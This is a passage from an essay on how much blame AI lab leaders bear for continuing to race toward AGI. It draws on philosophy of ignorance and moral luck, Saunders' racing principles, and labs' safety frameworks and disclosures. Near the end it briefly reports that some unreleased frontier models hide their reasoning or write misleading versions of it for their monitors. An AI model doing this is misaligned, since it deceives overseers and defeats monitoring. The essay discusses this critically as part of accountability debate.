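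His argument that the job is permissible as well as useful is weaker, because it rests mainly on his intuition about safety researchers he knows, such as Hubinger. Most of us struggle to believe that people we respect are doing something wrong. The intuition would be better evidence if it came from someone who didn't know them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Public resignations over AI safety were already familiar when Coxon left Anthropic. In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly resigned, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). They included Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and warned in a letter to colleagues that the world was "in peril". The journalist Frank Landymore found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

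Coxon was more direct, posting on September 8, 2026 that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

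Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would eventually force the company to skip steps in overseeing its models, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify going ahead. So he was not accusing his colleagues of a particular careless act. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon doubted that it could keep doing so in a race.

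Like Hubinger and Marks, Amodei supported much of what Coxon said. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He then published a plan to keep building. Paddo concludes that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts. The Next Web similarly suggests that Hubinger still thought the fear of worse competitors was a good enough reason to continue, while Coxon no longer did.

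By Lepora and Goodin's test, the colleagues who spoke up can't plead ignorance if continuing turns out to be wrong. But the test covers what people could and should have known, so OpenAI's staff would not escape blame by failing to think about the stakes. Without that provision, the test would perversely make honest people look worse than those who avoid thinking about the danger.

Someone could accept Carlsmith's argument and still think that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger is right to stay. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, while Carlsmith's clearest examples of people who are right to stay work on safety. But this defence of staying doesn't cover everyone at Anthropic, which also needs people to do work like Coxon's.

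It is less clear what one resignation achieves. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' joke, claims with mock confidence that governments would act decisively if worried researchers quit in public. It then advises them to found a safer lab of their own, which is how Anthropic began. Coxon avoided repeating that pattern by leaving the industry altogether.

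In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, he also asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or take the moment to "call for different conditions". They can make that call together without resigning. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately, according to Nolan. A company can ignore a letter more easily than a strike, but OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could overturn a board's decision by threatening to leave together. They could make the same threat over the next training run. Saying that one person can't change anything is therefore a poor excuse for a researcher who has never raised the idea with colleagues.

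## Do sincere belief or a lucky outcome change the blame?

Many people at Anthropic have said that AI could kill everyone, so they can't use ignorance as a defense. Others in the industry sincerely think the danger is science fiction. We can see how much this difference matters by imagining three leaders who each run a lab like the one in the shutdown case and who all carry on.

Dana thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible. Ruth thinks it is 10% if her lab builds AGI first and 30% if a rival does. Owen suspects the risk is serious, but he has told his safety team not to estimate it or raise the subject with him again.

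A lab needs an excuse only if continuing to race is wrong, so suppose it is. This could be because the lab is no safer than its rivals after all, or because nobody may impose such a risk on people without asking them.

### Not knowing the facts

*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing that it is sugar. She has poisoned him, but she seems blameless unless the mistake was her own fault. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) gives the example of Ed, who walks onto private land without realising it. If there were clear signs and Ed paid no attention, he is to blame for his ignorance and so for trespassing. If he watched for signs and still missed them, he is not to blame, because he only had to take ordinary care, which doesn't include looking up the boundaries at the municipal office before he set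 out.

But the care we expect of a walker is not enough for someone who might kill people. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) compares two people who want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he need only knock, put his head round the door and shout. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she may have to search every room, perhaps twice. Rosen similarly says that when an expert makes a high-stakes decision, we may fault them for not knowing something that was extremely hard to find out.

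Dana's position is like Jill's, so her blame depends largely on how she reached her opinion. If she studied the best arguments on both sides, let outside critics test her models, and still agreed with Newport, she made an honest mistake and deserves little blame. If she read one reassuring article and stopped there, she is more like Guerrero's dogsitter. He has read in Descartes that animals can't feel pain, so he keeps rolling a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail to save a few steps. He does this even though the dog appears to be in great pain each time, and he doesn't open the magazines on his coffee table that would correct him.

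Dana's confidence also matters. In another of Harman's examples, Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the white powder is sugar and a 50% chance that it is cyanide, and she puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. Alice doesn't know that it is cyanide, but nobody would excuse her. Harman concludes that a false belief might excuse someone, but that uncertainty does not. So if Dana gives the sceptics a 90% chance of being right and Ruth's 10% figure a 10% chance, she can't plead ignorance, because she is knowingly accepting a 1% risk if her lab wins.

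### How far back does the fault go?

Rosen and another philosopher, Michael Zimmerman, think ignorance excuses far more people than we usually assume. Suppose Dana would have learned the truth from a report she never read. On their view, she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for not reading the report. But if she sincerely thought the report was unimportant, she was ignorant about that too, and we have to look for an earlier fault. She is blameless unless we eventually find something she did knowing it was wrong, such as throwing the report away to spare herself bad news.

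According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most philosophers think this argument must contain a mistake, because it would excuse most ordinary wrongdoers. Few people can point to a moment when they knowingly chose to become ignorant.

Harman finds a gap in the argument. A doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies still believes that she ought to check it, so she has no false belief of the kind that excused Anne. Dana might similarly agree that leaders should read safety reports but never have got round to reading this one.

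William FitzPatrick, another critic, uses the example of Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks he is only being aggressive. FitzPatrick would blame him if his mistake comes from arrogance, laziness or overconfidence, even if he has never noticed these faults. Neil Levy replies that we can't reasonably expect people to correct faults they don't know they have. That is a fair defence of someone whom nobody has ever challenged, but a much weaker defence of Dana. Hundreds of experts have publicly told her that she may be wrong, so she has reason to question her belief even if she hasn't noticed her own arrogance.

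Sometimes the earlier fault is real but small. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who leaves a training session early to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the method for resuscitating infants, later uses the standard method on a drowning baby, and the baby dies. Rosen and Zimmerman can blame her, but it is hard to say how much, because many people skip ten minutes of a course. Dana can't use the same defence for skipping a briefing on whether her product could kill everyone, because she would know beforehand how much might depend on it.

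### Negligence, recklessness and wilful ignorance

Criminal law distinguishes recklessness from negligence. The *Model Penal Code*, on which many American states have based their criminal laws, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. A negligent person should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Both require falling far below the standard we expect of others in the same situation.

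These are legal definitions, but they are useful for moral questions too. Dana is negligent at worst, because she doesn't see the risk. Ruth sees it, so she is reckless if taking the risk is unjustifiable. A surgeon can knowingly take a substantial risk with a patient's life without being reckless, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* uses this example to explain why a proper purpose matters. So to show that Ruth was wrong to carry on because she was reckless, a critic first has to show that her justification fails.

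Owen's case is different because he has chosen not to know. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) describes a similar chief executive, who suspects his car company's managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never mention the matter again. Sarch calls people wilfully ignorant if they have serious enough suspicions and deliberately avoid reasonable steps to find out whether they are right.

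The Model Penal Code treats someone who is aware of a "high probability" as if they knew, but 10% isn't a high probability. Sarch thinks this test is too narrow. He says a suspicion of 30% or 40% can be enough, and the threshold may depend on how much harm could result. With eight billion lives at stake, the threshold should be very low. Anyone who goes ahead despite such suspicions is at least reckless.

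According to Webster's (2021) review of his book, Sarch thinks wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge if the person's breach of the duty to find out is serious enough. It is hard to think of a more serious breach than Owen's.

Owen is probably more to blame than Ruth, although she knows more. Ruth can say that she kept her lab open because it makes everyone safer. Owen can't have kept his open for that reason, because he has never checked whether it is safer than its rivals, and if it turns out to be safer, he was lucky.

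Owen's lab also can't escape blame by keeping bad news from him. Sarch argues that if employees culpably withhold information from their colleagues, the law can sometimes treat the company as if it knew. It would be strange if a lab became less blameworthy by hiding its risk estimates from its board.

### Mistakes about right and wrong

Now suppose Ruth's figures are correct, but carrying on is still wrong because she needed people's consent. She is then right about the facts but wrong to believe that being safer than her rivals is morally enough.

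Rosen thinks that moral mistakes can excuse people in the same way as factual ones. If President Truman was wrong to bomb Hiroshima, but ordered the attack only after weighing the moral arguments as carefully as such a grave decision required, Rosen thinks that Truman would be blameless, though he ought to feel regret.

Rosen says the same of a lord in the ancient Near East who owns slaves in a society where nobody questions slavery. Guerrero disagrees, because someone who confines and beats people has an obvious duty to ask whether doing so is permissible. Guerrero also doubts that it would have taken a moral genius to find the answer.

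Harman goes further and says that sincere moral beliefs don't excuse people even if they have thought hard about them. Her example is a businessman whose brother calls his methods ruthless. This bothers him, so he discusses it at length and concludes that companies help the economy by maximising profits and that progress always has casualties. Harman thinks he is still to blame. She suggests that blame depends on whether people care enough about what matters morally, and someone can reason carefully and still care too little.

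We seem to blame people who act wrongly on sincere moral beliefs. Few of us would forgive a gangster for a murder because he sincerely believed that he owed nothing to anyone outside his family. This can seem unfair to people who have done their honest best, and Harman accepts that some of them are unlucky, because their circumstances have made them worse people.

Unlike the gangster, Ruth carries on because she wants people to survive, so even on Harman's view she may deserve only mild blame. She would deserve more if it had never occurred to her to ask the people she was endangering, since that would suggest that she cares about their lives but not about their right to decide. Rosen's excuse would also be harder for her to use than it first appears, because a review as careful as the decision requires would have to include critics who don't own shares in her company.

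Ruth might instead be unsure whether she is doing wrong. Guerrero imagines a man called Douglas who can't decide whether it is wrong to kill a pig for dinner. Douglas has plenty of other food he knows is acceptable, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame for taking the chance, even if it turns out that killing pigs is fine. But Guerrero makes an exception for people who believe that something morally important compels them to act.

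Ruth can appeal to this exception because she believes closing her lab would put everyone in more danger. Unlike Douglas, she has no clearly acceptable option. This defence covers only her decision to stay in the race, because she can have no similar doubt that it is acceptable to tell the public what she thinks the odds are.

### Believing the convenient thing

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a 2026 reply to Scott Alexander's essay on moral rules and AI labs, distinguishes factual from moral beliefs much as Harman does. Suppose you ask your guests not to destroy your things. A guest who smashes a glass on purpose breaks this rule even if they see nothing wrong with smashing glasses, but a guest who drops one by accident doesn't. The reply argues that, in the same way, people break a rule against supporting dangerous labs only if they themselves, and not just their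 accuser, believe the lab is dangerous.

On this view, Ruth might be breaking a rule against building doomsday machines, but Dana can't be. Some commenters object that rules are supposed to bind people with different beliefs, and that a rule like "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is so short. The author answers that hardly anyone takes that rule literally, since driving a car might kill someone. People really mean that you must not murder, and murder has to be intentional.

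That answer is good but incomplete, because there is more than one rule. A guest who drops a glass while juggling it hasn't destroyed it on purpose, but you could still be annoyed with them for juggling. Similarly, there could be a rule against building a powerful new technology without properly checking whether it might kill everyone. Dana can break that rule even if she sincerely believes there is no danger, just as Jill can't defend herself by saying she was sure the house was empty.

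Dana's belief is also very convenient, since giving it up might mean giving up her company. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams points out that people who benefit from a wrong often fail to see it because they don't want to. Harman thinks such people may be blameworthy even if they followed all the usual rules of careful inquiry. This fits the reply to Alexander, which advises people to say so if their real complaint is that someone has mistaken beliefs. The complaint against Dana would be that she formed an opinion about everyone's survival to suit herself.

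Ruth's belief that AGI would be three times as dangerous in her rivals' hands is convenient too. If she is wrong, she has made a factual mistake, and whether it excuses her depends on whether she was careless. She therefore has to study her rivals' safety work as thoroughly as Dana has to study the danger. She could start by asking whether she would accept the same evidence from a rival who claimed to be safer than she is.

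### Does honesty make it worse?

These distinctions have the awkward result that people who admit the risk are open to a more serious accusation than people who don't. Critics can call Ruth reckless because she says openly that her work might kill everyone. Dana has always laughed at the idea, so they can call her negligent at most, which the law usually treats as less serious. Similarly, anyone who wants to accuse Dario Amodei of gambling with people's lives can quote his estimate of the risk, while an executive who has never given a number is harder to accuse.

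If we blamed people in this way, labs would have an incentive to stop estimating the risk. Sarch says that courts punish wilful ignorance partly because people would have a similar incentive to avoid learning the facts if ignorance always excused them.

Part of the result is correct. If two people speed past a school and only one knows that children are about to come out, the one who knows is doing something worse. But that is because of what the driver knows, and keeping quiet about it would not make the driver any less to blame. Ruth would be more to blame if she privately believed the risk was 10% and told everyone there was none, because telling the truth gives governments and voters a chance to stop her.

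Denying the danger also deprives Dana of Ruth's defence that a rival would be worse. If she has considered the evidence carefully, she is still less to blame than Ruth would be if that defence failed. But if she brushed the warnings aside, she exposed everyone to the same danger without even a good reason in mind.

### Two reckless drivers

The philosopher Thomas Nagel compared two people who drive equally recklessly. A pedestrian steps in front of one and dies, while the other gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver more. But neither driver controlled where the pedestrian was, and most people also think we shouldn't blame anyone for things they can't control. *The Problem of Moral Luck* calls this a contradiction in our common-sense ideas about responsibility.

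The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a view on which the unlucky driver is responsible for more, because someone died, but is no more blameworthy. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart similarly asked why we should punish a criminal less because the intended harm happened not to occur, if the criminal is just as dangerous and wicked.

This seems right for AI labs. Suppose two labs have the same evidence and each launches an AGI with a 10% risk of catastrophe. One AGI kills everyone and the other cures cancer. The first lab has caused eight billion deaths and the second none, but their leaders made the same decision and are equally at fault for it.

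Luck also affects which lab gets to launch. The leader in the shutdown case has a three in four chance of losing the race and never launching an AGI. *The Problem of Moral Luck* mentions two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, but only one is offered a bribe. We might be more lenient with the judge who isn't offered one, because that judge hasn't done anything wrong. The same leniency doesn't apply to the leader, whose lab has taken part in the race even if it loses.

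People may blame the unlucky driver more because an accident suggests that someone was driving badly. That inference is reasonable when we don't know how they drove, and it applies to labs too. Suppose we think a launch was equally likely to have carried a 1% or a 30% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe followed, we should be 97% sure that the launch was the riskier kind. If nothing went wrong, there would still be a 41% chance that it was the riskier kind. A safe outcome is therefore only weak evidence that the lab was careful.

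A leader might also say that nobody could have predicted how the disaster would happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats this as a separate debate from the one about knowing that you are doing wrong. Some philosophers think you are responsible only for the particular kind of harm you foresaw, while others think foreseeing some general kind of harm is enough. Suppose Ruth worries that her AGI will seize power, but terrorists steal it and use it to design a virus. Having imagined a different disaster would be a poor excuse, because she had been warning for years that AGI could kill everyone.

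Nagel thought that the problem might have no solution. People don't choose their talents, their temperaments or the times they live in, so if we never blamed people for anything that depended on luck, we might never blame anyone. Lab leaders have no special defence in saying that they were born ambitious and happened to be good at computer science, because the same reasoning would excuse every drunk driver.

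### When nobody is left to blame

Talk of faulting a lab "for the consequences" of the race is therefore misleading. A driver who kills a pedestrian can be tried and confronted by the victim's family, but if an AI kills everyone, no one will be left to hold a trial or confront the leader, who will also be dead.

If AGI goes well, on the other hand, people will probably thank the lab that built it and forget about the risk. Anyone alive to judge a lab by its results will find that it hasn't killed everyone, so if we waited for the results, we could never blame a lab for causing human extinction, even if it had launched an AGI with a 90% chance of doing so. If humanity instead survived but permanently lost control of its future, people could still blame the lab, but they might have no power to do anything about it.

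The threat of punishment afterwards can't deter a lab from risking extinction either, because nobody would be left to carry it out. The police don't wait for a drunk driver to hit someone, and we have even more reason to judge labs before anything happens. We can already ask how much risk a leader is imposing, what they know or should have found out, and why they are carrying on. The answers won't change when the outcome is known, so anyone who would condemn Ruth if the 10% chance came up should condemn her now.

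## What would a lab have to do for continuing to be defensible?

The best argument for carrying on in the shutdown case assumes that the three rivals will race whatever the leader does, that the leader's lab is much safer than theirs, that its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that advantage, and that there is no better option, such as stopping together. The leader's own decisions can undermine these claims. A leader can't go on saying that the lab is the careful one after cutting its safety budget, or that nobody else would stop after turning down a joint halt.

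Anyone who relies on the argument therefore takes on some duties:

| What the argument assumes | What the lab then has to do |
|---|---|
| The lab is safer than its rivals | Stay safer by a clear margin and let outsiders check |
| It barely speeds up the race | Avoid setting the pace |
| The rivals won't stop | Work for a slowdown that binds everyone |
| Nobody can hold a world vote on the risk | Tell people the truth about it anyway |
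| All of this is still true | Say in advance what would make the lab stop |

William Saunders draws a similar list from experience in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He spent three years on OpenAI teams that were preparing to control systems smarter than people, and resigned after losing trust in the company's leaders. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people because you think the world is better off if you win than if someone else does. This definition covers the leading lab even if it doesn't speed up its rivals.

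He proposes eight principles. Two apply to any decision that might end in disaster. He says you should seek the broadest legitimate authority you can get for it, and shouldn't impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Four are about races. You should have an exit strategy, keep checking how close the race really is, weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing, and seriously try the alternatives. The seventh is not to give power to people nobody can hold to account. The eighth is to notice when you can't live up to your own principles, and he thinks the safest default then is to leave. He prefers principles to a fresh calculation each time because people in a race may be misinformed or biased without knowing it.

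### How much safer is safe enough?

By staying in the race, the leader's lab creates a 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself and removes a 7.5% chance (a quarter of 30%) that a rival would have caused one in its place. The benefit is three times the harm. Saunders says a benefit of 1.1 times the harm would not justify such a risk, while ten times might, if you are confident that you haven't made a tenfold mistake. The leader's ratio is well short of ten, and a lab with a 28% risk would have a ratio of only 1.07.

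To reach ten to one against rivals with a 30% risk, a lab would need a risk of 3% or less, and at 3% it could not speed up the race at all. At 1%, it could add at most half a percentage point of risk by speeding up the race. Few people who put the risk from their rivals' AGI at 30% put the risk from their own that low.

This standard may be too strict. If the leader's figures are right and the lab closes because three to one isn't good enough, the expected death toll rises by 400 million. Saunders says he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, because some failures are impossible to recover from. But a catastrophe at a rival's lab would be just as irreversible.

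The margin makes more sense as protection against mistakes. With a ratio of three to one, the leader can underestimate the lab's risk by a factor of three before the advantage disappears. If the lab also adds two points through haste, the advantage is gone once its true risk reaches 22%. A mistake of that size is plausible because leaders are tempted to think their own lab is the careful one. A leader who can show only a slim advantage should therefore assume the lab has none.

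Saunders also ranks the evidence a lab might offer, from a mathematical proof of safety at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. He thinks a proof is impossible for AI. A safety case, which ranks lower, is an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen, accepted by most scientists and supported by tests. It is much worse if a model has shown dangerous behaviour and its developers have patched it without understanding the cause. He calls this "unacceptably perilous", because nobody knows how many similar problems remain.

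The labs seem to be in the lower half of this list for their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

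It is also hard to show that one lab is much safer than another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September against dismissing the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's failure alone, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He said every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. That attitude is responsible, but it is hard to reconcile with a lab's claim to be three times safer than its competitors.

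OpenAI responded to the incident with precautions including new monitoring, which adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

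Outsiders can't settle a dispute like that unless someone independent can inspect the lab. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in October the company agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic deserves credit for doing this without waiting for its rivals.

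### Setting the pace

Amodei (2026) answers the worry that a careful lab speeds everyone up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that Anthropic exists to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. For example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

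He admits this plan has a tension. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, despite many mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks even Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate, so the second race does not make up for the first. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can still lead by example from second place. This is a strong objection, because if a lab slightly behind the front can have most of the good influence, a lab that wants to avoid speeding up the race has little reason to be first.

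Anthropic has slowed down in some ways. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would postpone it further if its safety work wasn't ready. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei argues that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

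But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. The shutdown case can illustrate a more charitable explanation.

Suppose again that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the leader's lab alone spends six extra weeks on safety, its own risk falls from 10% to about 9.9%, but the total risk falls by only 0.03 percentage points, because the lab will probably not win. If all four labs take the same six weeks, the total falls by 0.3 points, ten times as much, which saves about 24 million lives in expectation. Delaying alone even raises the total risk if it lowers the lab's chance of winning from 25% to below 24.85% and the rivals gain what it loses.

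A lab can therefore call for a law imposing a longer delay than it would accept alone without being inconsistent. Delaying alone is easier to justify if safety work is faster. If that work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the lab can lose about 0.9 percentage points of its chance of winning before the delay does harm. Delaying alone is also worth more if rivals have been rushing to catch up with the lab and slow down when it does. A front-runner therefore has more reason to wait than a lab in third place.

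Anthropic has also paused the general release of its new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This could slow rivals who learn from its products, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using the models itself. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Waiting before using a new model for research addresses that speedup more directly than withholding the model from customers.

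OpenAI's record is mixed too. On August 18 it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes how new safeguards were guiding the speed of its work, and ten days later it began training a much more powerful model. On September 21 it called for shared standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, where the first of its three main goals includes building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI wants this researcher to work on alignment, but it could also speed up the rest of the company's research. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has since said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

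### What the labs have promised to do about their rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead, which on paper goes further than any of these delays. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

A promise like this could do a lot of good. If one of the three riskier labs in the shutdown case joined the leader's lab, and its whole chance of winning passed to that lab, the total risk would fall from 25% to 20%. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. In September 2026, the commentator Dave Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI kept competing. Saunders, who worked at OpenAI, mentioned the clause as an alternative to racing but thought it mostly unrealistic.

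The charter covers only a rival that OpenAI could trust. The companies' safety frameworks also deal with rivals who are less careful, and they have become more permissive over time:

| Date | Framework | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic may loosen its own limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
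| October 2024 | Anthropic's second version | It may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's unsafe release, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's third version | No general promise to pause; stronger safeguards depend on rivals having them or on Anthropic having a clear lead |

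According to GovAI, Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals didn't have them. In the third version of its policy, it promises weaker safeguards and says when it will strengthen them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two situations in which the company will delay its most advanced models if necessary. In one, Anthropic has a significant lead, so it can wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its close competitors can already make such an argument, and Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

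Neither situation matches the shutdown case, where the race is close and the rivals are careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It will also probably rarely have the lead that the first promise requires, if Amodei is right that the American labs are only a few months apart.

Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's help seems to have doubled the overall rate of progress and further acceleration looks likely. In July Anthropic clarified that progress must do more than greatly exceed what it would be without AI, since AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. METR's finding of nearly doubled speed is close to the threshold, but as reported it compares progress with and without AI's help, which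 Anthropic has said isn't enough.

### Did Anthropic break its promises?

Even before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics had accused it of retreating. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to design tests for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current one. On May 14 it decided that a new security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Later that month it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the new standard, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* attacked Anthropic's record. Anthropic said it made the security change because few employees could steal a model and the dangers it was guarding against mostly didn't depend on theft.

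After Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, the post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the company had broken important promises that people relied on. Its author was grateful that Anthropic had announced this in advance, but thought the broken promises would make future coordination harder among labs and between labs and governments.

GovAI takes a milder view. It says Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for careless rivals, or dropped it openly. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI thinks the third was best, and notes that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protections. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It also thinks Anthropic could have made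 more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He never thought voluntary commitments had to be ironclad to be useful. If many companies adopt a precaution, or just agree that it matters, governments will find it easier to require. He hoped such practices would become a minimum standard for regulation if politicians took the risk seriously.

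This has already happened to some extent. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and says these helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky's defence doesn't address the complaint about trust. A lab that says it would stop if its rivals did needs them to believe it, and they have less reason to if they have seen it drop an earlier promise that became hard to keep. Dropping promises therefore does the most damage to the prospect of a joint slowdown, which would do the most good.

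### Telling people the truth

A lab that can't ask everyone's permission can at least tell people what it is doing. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies continuing partly by pointing to its rivals, it has to explain how they compare with it, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on this argument. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the danger from other developers' models.

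These are very nearly the right requirements for the leader in the shutdown case. Their weakness is that Anthropic does most of the checking itself, which GovAI compares to a company grading its own homework. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, although since April the Trust has been able to request one at any time. In July, Anthropic also stopped promising a completely unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises one to at least 200 people.

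Honesty also depends on what a lab emphasises. In November Amodei objected to comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He said the risks depend on what people do, and that "we can make them very small" if we make the right choices. This is compatible with his 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, if he expects people may choose badly. But anyone deciding whether to accept the risk needs to hear both statements. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

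Anonymous employees told the public, through Mills, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. Amodei announced the pause in releases six days later.

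Anthropic's answer is correct, and it makes the disclosure more important. People can refuse to buy a dangerous product, but they can't avoid the risk from a model that a lab uses only in its own research. A lab with such models has to tell outsiders that they exist and what has gone wrong with them.

It also has to let its staff speak. When Saunders left OpenAI, the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that could cost them millions of dollars in shares if they criticised it. It kept these agreements secret from current staff and began to withdraw them only after they became public. Saunders worried that the company could dismiss a safety adviser who disagreed with a launch and then stop that person from warning anyone. At a minimum, any lab that asks the public to trust its judgement has to rule out agreements that would prevent people from raising safety concerns,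 as Anthropic's policy now does.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Saunders wants a racing lab to write down when and how it would stop. His two examples of when to stop are a lead so big that the lab no longer needs to hurry, and a change in the lab or its rivals that means the lab's victory would do less good. He thinks a lab could stop making its models more intelligent and work on making them reliable, though he doesn't expect it to stop all work.

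Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is better than refusing to consider stopping, but he doesn't say what would change his mind. The promise is also weak because the people who would have to change their minds have the most to lose by doing so.

A useful condition would name an event that others could observe, someone outside the company to judge whether it had happened, and what the lab would then do. For example, a lab could promise to stop training more capable models if METR found that its current ones were deceiving their monitors and nobody could explain why. Saunders would probably want someone other than the chief executive to decide. He credits OpenAI with promising, as he and several colleagues had urged, not to release models it rated as high or critical risks unless it could reduce the danger.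 But he was uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers on whether a model was safe enough.

That promise became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI rated a model called Astra "Critical" for its hacking abilities, the first model to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out the stronger safeguards the company required for release. Releasing Astra with these safeguards is consistent with the promise if they really reduce the danger, so it matters a great deal who decides whether they do.

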